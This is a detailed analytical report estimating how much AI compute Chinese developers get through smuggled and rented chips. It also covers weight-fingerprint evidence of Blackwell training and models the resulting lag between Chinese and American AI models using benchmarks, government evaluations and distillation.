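Smugglers obtain restricted chips through buyers outside China, who pass them on to customers inside it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contains the first detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled. Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000, but the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

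CNAS based this on press investigations and Chinese online marketplaces. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. CNAS's researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same goods.

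CNAS and later analysts used Monte Carlo simulations to combine such fragments into a total. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values. A computer then draws one value at random from each range, combines them into a possible total, and repeats the process many times. The middle result is the median, and the spread of results gives the 90% range. The analyst's choice of ranges limits how accurate the estimate can be.

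ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. Zakaria's median for that simulation had been 240,000 until American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. That one case raised the median by 30%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a separate and somewhat higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total both from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from chips reaching customers in China.

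On the diversion side, Epoch AI collected every public allegation and arrived at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute. One is the Supermicro indictment. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, while Nvidia's own survey of its sites found only about 86,000. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China. The model allows for both, and then for the cases that nobody has discovered:

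smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI's median for the last term, the detection rate, is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Its median result of 530,000 H100e from this side implies that about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 reached China. From that 130,000, a detection rate of 10% would give 1.3 million H100e and a rate of 80% about 165,000. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which investigators detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, of which they detect about a third. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either, so the detection rate, the most important number in the calculation, is a reasoned guess.

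The resale side counts sellers in China:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips that pass through vendors

For 2024, the midpoint estimates are around 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. About 82% of chips pass through these vendors, so the total is about 146,000. The simulation tends to produce higher totals because a few vendors may be very large. For the whole period, its median is 700,000 H100e and its range reaches 2.3 million.

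Epoch AI averaged the estimates from the two sides, giving the diversion side more weight. The combined range is narrower than either original range, but averaging random draws narrows a range automatically, so the result looks more certain than the evidence justifies. The two sides also rely on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips.

The estimates differ partly because they convert chips into H100e differently. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older A100s, so its 140,000 chips equal only about 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk treated them all as H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, and gets 480,000 H100e against ChinaTalk's 312,000. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's median would raise ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to about 3.05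 million H100e, a small change compared with the uncertainty over rented chips.

Customs records support the idea that a large flow of smuggled chips reaches China, but they don't establish its size. China recorded over $3 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports to China, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates the suspicious shipments to between April 2024 and June 2025. Smuggling would produce a mismatch in this direction, because an exporter who breaks American rules has reason to misdescribe the shipment, while the importer has much less to hide from Chinese customs, since selling the chips is legal inside China.

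At the price per unit in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Smugglers charge more than the manufacturer's price, so the real number could be lower. The mismatch could also have innocent causes, since Malaysia may not record goods that only pass through its ports as exports, and some of the servers may contain no restricted chips. The flow probably overlaps with cases Epoch AI already counted, so adding it to the 660,000 would probably count some chips twice.

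Searching trade records for individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, since they include only chips that documents mention explicitly. Estimates of several billion dollars therefore depend largely on indictments, press reports and assumptions about undetected shipments.

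### Rented chips

Rented compute is the largest of the four sources and the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known data centers that companies built abroad for Chinese customers. The biggest is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria added projects for Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, then used tender documents and news reports to estimate how much Chinese companies rent in American, European and other Asian data centers. Finally, he multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered capacity.

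Estimates of rented compute depend on that last multiplier, much as estimates of smuggled chips depend on the detection rate. The evidence for it is thin because cloud companies do not have to publish who their customers are. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. He thinks the least is known about the smaller cloud companies, since he had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity but could not tell how many of the companies had agreed.

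A single project can be very large. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, costing more than $2.5 billion. Even if they are all B200s, the slower of the main Blackwell chips, they equal about 82,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei's site at Horinger. About a dozen projects of that size would add up to Zakaria's median estimate of rented compute.

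The Institute for Progress estimated that nearly a quarter of China's compute was rented, compared with ChinaTalk's 36%, and that a fifth was smuggled, slightly more than ChinaTalk estimated. By either estimate, roughly half of the supply comes from outside licensed sales and Chinese factories, though the next indictment or lease could change that figure considerably. Both estimates describe a period before the November 2026 rule on remote access, when renting was mostly lawful.

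ChinaTalk seems to overstate the problem when it warns that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, will probably keep Chinese developers from using the rented chips for large-scale training. The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, but the chips in one Malaysian cluster sit in the same place. An engineer in Beijing only has to send instructions and receive results, so a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. One of the article's readers made a similar objection and suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. Those limits would restrict training on Chinese users' data and serving Chinese customers from abroad, but a developer can train on public text anywhere.

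### Traces of restricted chips in published models

In November 2026, a different kind of evidence came from the models themselves. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined models whose developers had published the weights, or parameters. His report for Unemployment Labs, a small non-profit research group, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, finds patterns matching Blackwell chips in six models that four Chinese companies have released since April 2026. Earlier models from these companies match Hopper chips.

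The method relies on the random numbers that software fills a model with before training. PyTorch generates the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. An accelerator divides this work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where in the model each random number goes. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

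The number of processing units, and so their arrangement, differs between generations of Nvidia chips. The Hopper chips have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia pairs with its own general-purpose processor, have 152. Each unit runs 2,048 workers on a large job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

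Training then changes nearly all the numbers, but a few survive. For example, a model has weights for every symbol in its vocabulary, and training barely changes the weights of symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested each match on other weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some combination will fit fairly well by chance. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue put the best accidental match at about 8 standard deviations from random, while the matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

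DePue then checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. He also ran the software on real chips, and *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, gives the results for two DeepSeek models. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek's V3, but a B300 could not. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which have the same layout as the H100. For the newer V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly and 16 more very closely, while the H100 reproduced none.

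| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Checked on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | No |

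The evidence that these models began on Blackwell chips is strong, and for V4-Flash it is very strong. An AMD chip with half its units switched off can produce the same layouts, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. He thinks it very unlikely for the other five, because someone would have had to configure every AMD chip in an odd way for no obvious reason. Kimi K3.1-Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and may have inherited its pattern, so it adds little separate evidence.

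As of mid-November, nobody outside DePue's group had fully repeated the tests on real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news article, reports DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he did not name them.

The pattern's implications for export controls are less clear. A developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on another, though it would have little reason to. More importantly, the weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. A Blackwell chip in a Thai data center leaves the same pattern as one in Shanghai, and renting the Thai one was generally legal when these models were made. The method can't distinguish legal from illegal Hopper chips either, because the H800, which Nvidia legally sold to China for about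 a year, has the same layout as the H100.

Other evidence points to both routes. Three people told The Information that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot may well have done both, but the White House published no technical evidence for the allegation.

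Not every Chinese developer has moved to Blackwell. Soha reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper chips, while the delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised chips it designed itself. The survey would not detect companies that rent Blackwells only to run models.

DePue also estimated how many chips the developers needed, from the size of each model and the amount of training data. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives about 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. For V4-Flash, Kasanmascheff reports an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 chips for six to eight weeks, assuming they ran at 35% of their rated speed, and a wider range of 250 to 4,500. These figures cover only the final training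 run for each model, and DePue's group says it is not confident in them, according to The Vanguard.

Even so, the order of magnitude is useful. Twelve thousand Blackwells equal about 27,000 to 41,000 H100e, depending on the type, which is about 1% of ChinaTalk's total. Smuggling or renting alone could have supplied many times that number, so knowing that Chinese developers use Blackwells does little to narrow the estimates of either. Nearly all of that total is also left for experiments, less successful training runs and serving users.

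### Five percent, ten percent and an eighth

Writers on both sides of the debate quote different figures for China's share of AI compute, and the three most common measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate from customs records is that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China. ChinaTalk says that China has access to about an eighth.

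Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Epoch AI's ownership figure includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly, but excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. It can be rebuilt from ChinaTalk's numbers and the world total of 20 million H100e that Zakaria took from Epoch AI.

| Chips included | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
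|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The top row is close to Epoch AI's 5%, and the third, which covers everything inside China, is close to the customs-based 10%. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, the third row would be 10.1%. The close match is probably partly luck, because the customs-based figure uses different data and starts in 2022, and nobody knows how many smuggled servers the customs records include. The three figures don't contradict one another, because they measure compute by ownership, location and use.

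The Chinese share in the last row is 14%, but the 90% range for ChinaTalk's total would put it anywhere between 9% and 24%. The share also depends on the world total. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's published world figure was only a little over 15 million H100e, and the same Chinese chips would make up 19% of that. A share means little unless the Chinese and world totals refer to the same date, because the world's stock is more than doubling each year and a gap of a few months can shift the result by several points.

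The 5% figure is comparable to other ownership figures, such as the more than 70% of the world's compute that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own. Comparing it with the compute that OpenAI uses would be misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute and would look tiny in a count of chips owned. The figure that includes rented compute, though uncertain, is the right one for judging what Chinese developers can train and run. The 9% or 10% figure is better for judging what they would keep if every foreign provider stopped renting to them.

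All of these shares are small next to those of the largest American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total and nearly twice what ChinaTalk counts for all Chinese users. Those users include online retailers, universities and government offices as well as AI developers. Google likewise needs much of its compute for search, advertising and its cloud customers.

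### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Every figure above is in H100e, which measures only arithmetic speed and can therefore greatly understate the H20's value for inference. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e, but memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run decode, the stage of inference in which a model writes its reply.

Suppose a chip must read 70 gigabytes of parameters to generate each fragment of text. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for about 48 fragments, and an H20 reads 4,000, enough for about 57. Serving many users in one pass raises both numbers without changing the comparison much. For this kind of work, an H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s rather than 0.15, and China's H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the total when each H20 counts as 0.15.

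The H20 does much worse on prefill and training, which are limited by arithmetic speed, so its value depends on the mix of work. But developers increasingly use inference to build models as well as to run them. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* points out that they use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training strengthens what led to the successful ones. A count in H100e therefore understates what H20s add to both building and running models.

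The unit also undervalues the newest chips, most of which are outside China. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), another ixbt article, describes an Epoch AI index for inference by AI agents. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A GB300 counts as eight H200s on this index, but as about 3.4 in arithmetic speed. Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's capacity for this work but 50% of its peak arithmetic.

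The index leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Switching to this index could easily lower China's share of the world's compute, because Chinese companies have bought no Blackwells legally and have only those that they rent or that smugglers bring in. Switching to memory speed alone would probably raise that share because of the H20. Which correction is larger depends on how many of the rented chips are Blackwells, and nobody publishes that number either.

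ChinaTalk's count probably overstates the compute that developers get from Chinese chips, because it uses the speeds the chips' makers claim, and the software needed to reach those speeds is less mature than Nvidia's. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models with known hardware, all developed entirely in China by 2025, had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Exceptions include an image model that Zhipu says it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

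A developer therefore could not use all 2.8 million H100e to train one large model. Domestic chips make up nearly a third of the total and mostly run finished models, and the H20s are poorly suited to training. The smuggled chips are often fast enough, but Nvidia won't service large clusters of them, and outsiders don't know how well other engineers can keep them working. Among the legal purchases, the A100s, A800s and H800s that suit pre-training amount to only about 217,000 H100e, all from 2023 or earlier. A Chinese developer who wants a larger or newer cluster for pre-training has to rent it, buy it from smugglers, or make do with domestic chips.

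## From a gap in compute to a gap in AI models

To turn an estimate of China's chips into a forecast of how far Chinese models will trail American ones, analysts work through several steps. A country has a stock of compute, one of its developers gets a share of it for a training run, and the developer's methods determine how much that run achieves. The product is the run's effective compute:

effective compute = national compute × share given to the run × algorithmic efficiency

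If a new method needs a third as many operations as an older one for the same result, a developer who adopts it triples its effective compute without buying more chips. This is called algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The last step, from effective compute to capability, assumes that two models trained with equal effective compute are equally capable.

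### The lag formula

Suppose the leading country's best run has R times the effective compute of the follower's, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year in both countries. After t years the follower has gᵗ ÷ R times what the leader has today. The follower reaches today's frontier when gᵗ = R, which gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The leader has moved on by then, so the follower stays the same number of months behind.

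Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so R is about 7. The compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly fivefold each year, so g is about 5. The lag is then 12 × ln 7 ÷ ln 5, or about 14.5 months. If algorithmic progress also triples effective compute each year, and both countries get the new methods at once, g rises to 15 and the lag falls to 8.6 months.

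In the 14-month case, Chinese developers copy an American training recipe unchanged and wait until they have the chips to run it. In the nine-month case, they also use each later improvement, so they need fewer chips than the Americans did. Each month of delay in getting those improvements adds about 0.4 months to the nine-month lag (ln 3 ÷ ln 15), so a six-month delay would make it about 11 months.

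The table adds a slower case, in which hardware grows only 2.6-fold a year, like the world's installed compute, and methods improve threefold.

| Compute ratio R | Lag, g = 5 | Lag, g = 7.8 | Lag, g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (Chinese run gets three times the share of national compute) | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.5 (China's compute doubles) | 9.3 months | 7.3 months | 5.6 months |
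| 7 | 14.5 months | 11.4 months | 8.6 months |
| 14 (China's compute halves) | 19.7 months | 15.4 months | 11.7 months |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of compute, large changes in compute have modest effects on it. A control that halved China's compute would add three to five months to the lag, and so would each further halving. The count of smuggled or rented chips could quite possibly be off by a factor of two, but that error would also shift the forecast by only a few months.

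Assuming equal growth in the two countries is convenient but probably favors China. If the follower grows more slowly, the formula should use the follower's growth factor, and R rises every year. Suppose that each year Chinese training compute triples, American training compute grows fivefold, and methods improve threefold in both countries. The lag starts at 10.6 months, reaches 13.4 months a year later, and keeps growing by nearly three months a year. A steady lag over several years would therefore suggest that Chinese developers' effective compute has grown as fast as the Americans', regardless of the customs figures.

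### Measured lags

Researchers can also start from finished models. They take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find the earliest American model that scored as high, and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Every model at the frontier of that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The average is a little shorter than the formula's most favorable result for R = 7. The range is harder to reconcile with the formula, since the compute ratio can hardly have changed enough to move the lag from four months to 14 and back. Release dates and the successes and setbacks of individual laboratories must account for much of the variation.

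A second comparison is between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and the best of which are now mostly Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Epoch AI put the average difference at 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But it finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates of the lag probably differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so an open model can match a closed one released four months earlier and still be far below one released last week.

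The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or CAISI (2026), found a longer lag in its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its staff ran the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber attack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results they used item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade exams whose questions differ in difficulty:

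probability of solving a task = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

The function σ turns a number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties that best match all the scores, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

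CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

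The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models only on cyber skills, in two ways. In the first, described in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 performed like American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro like one released five months before. In the second, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI staff estimate that the 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro fell short of a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. These results put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer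 of these simulations, and it warns against extending either result to other skills.

Published estimates of the lag for V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, CAISI judged the model about level with American models that were two months old. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using tests it had committed to before seeing the results.

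| Study | Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese against best American | Many benchmarks in one index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open against best closed | Same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, four subjects | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
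| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to have closed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's best models, in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 was also third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, but it had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

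Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in Kimi K3 that the rankings had not shown. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The two agencies didn't convert these results into a lag in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results. In September, open models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind on cyber benchmarks.

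The latest reading is less favorable to China. At the end of November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese scores slightly. According to the same article, the lag could reach nine months if American companies succeed in protecting their models from copying.

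### What the tests miss

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, when the questions and answers appear in the text they collect. V4 Pro's scores are consistent with such training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks more widely and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

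If that correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models, the lag would be close to eight months. The correction may be too large, though, because private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and a poorly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the model on servers it rented and first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

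Some tests are also too easy to separate the leading models. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 95% and 100% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, so these tests could show almost no gap even if one existed. The newsletter Interconnects also criticizes CAISI and Epoch AI for testing programming with a basic loop and a fixed budget, when developers train their models to work inside much richer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Better tools would probably raise everyone's scores, but the standard tests don't show which country's models would gain more.

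Open models can also improve after release as outside developers adapt them, and tests on release day don't measure these gains. Jin and colleagues found that the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard benchmarks. The advantage shrank as model size increased, so it matters less at the frontier.

Finally, release dates are an imperfect measure of the gap. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, so the lag between releases can be shorter or longer than the lag between laboratories. The lag also depends on when someone measures it. It is shortest just after a strong Chinese release, then grows until the next one.

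### Why followers need less compute

The measured lags mostly fall between four and eight months, shorter than the roughly nine to 14 months that the formula gives with R = 7. At g = 15, a lag of seven months corresponds to a compute ratio of only 4.9, and a lag of four months to a ratio of 2.5. Chinese developers thus seem to do better than their country's share of chips would suggest.

The share of national compute used in one training run is the easiest factor to change. CSIS estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one before accounting for the faster American chips. But a developer needs only a small part of a country's chips. The five largest training runs that DePue examined together used about 1% of the compute available to Chinese users. Pooling chips for one company, as Harithas suggested,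 could make its run several times larger but would leave fewer chips for other companies.

Pooling has physical limits, however. China's National Unified Computing Power Network, a state project begun in 2022 to share computing capacity across regions, had a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. That is equivalent to about 75,000 H100s at the speed CSIS assumes for that chip. The network's chips sit at many sites, so they can serve many separate users more easily than they can train one model.

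The second reason is that methods are published, which the formula already accounts for when g is 15. Barnett traced 17 technical innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. Researchers elsewhere had paid for the experiments behind the other 12 and published the results. Barnett notes that DeepSeek's true share may be even lower, because companies tend to cite their own work. American laboratories now publish much less about their best models than they used to, so the assumption that methods are shared immediately is doubtful for the newest ones.

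A developer can learn from a rival's success even without reading the rival's paper. When OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could improve by working through long chains of reasoning, other developers knew that the approach was worth using their chips on and could skip many of the experiments that had failed. Following therefore takes less compute than leading, and a developer can stay close behind for years without the resources to take the lead.

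### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's finished model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. These answers are better training material than most text on the internet, and they often include worked steps. The developer's model then needs less training to reach a given level than if the developer had to find good solutions by trial and error. The lag formula doesn't include distillation, since it substitutes the leader's compute for the follower's.

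American officials believe that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, The Korea Times reports. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction, and that American firms also help supply the data that Chinese developers train on. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. The committee has political reasons to stress theft, and some of the evidence is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how many months distillation saves.

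Kimi K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for its weakness at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for exploits, which leaves fewer answers for another developer to train on. But the model could also have this weakness because its developer spent little effort on cyber skills.

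A developer that distills a leading model can come close to matching it, but has to wait for that model to exist and must find another source of improvement to surpass it. American companies can also make distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having trouble with hidden reasoning. If the defenses work, the lag should lengthen even if China's supply of chips stays the same, so export controls would not explain the whole change.

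### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, an open-weight model that performed close to the best American ones on public benchmarks. Its technical report put the training cost at about $5.6 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million by multiplying the roughly 2.8 million H800 chip-hours it used, on a cluster of 2,048 chips, by an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest American one at the time, could supply the same number of chip-hours in 28 hours. The final run was small by American standards, and a company of moderate size could have afforded it.

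DeepSeek kept the training run small partly through the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small program inside the model picks which groups of parameters handle each token. DeepSeek also worked around the H800's one real handicap, its slow links to other chips. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing traffic between chips, using a scheduling technique that American researchers had published in 2014.

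The figure leaves out most of what it takes to develop a model. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the compute needed to serve users. As an illustration, if the experiments took ten times as much compute as the final run, the total would be about 31 million chip-hours, or about 21 months on the same 2,048 chips.

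V3 is also a poor test of the controls because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023 and which match the H100's arithmetic speed. It is good evidence that skilled engineers can overcome slow links between chips, but much weaker evidence about what they could do without fast chips.

### Which discoveries a compute cap would have stopped

If better methods can make up for missing chips, it matters whether a country short of chips can still discover them. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, studied this by listing 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in its Llama 3 model or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he read the original paper and estimated how many operations its experiments took in total and how fast the hardware was.

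Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they reorganized a calculation without changing its result and nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model across chips, took few operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

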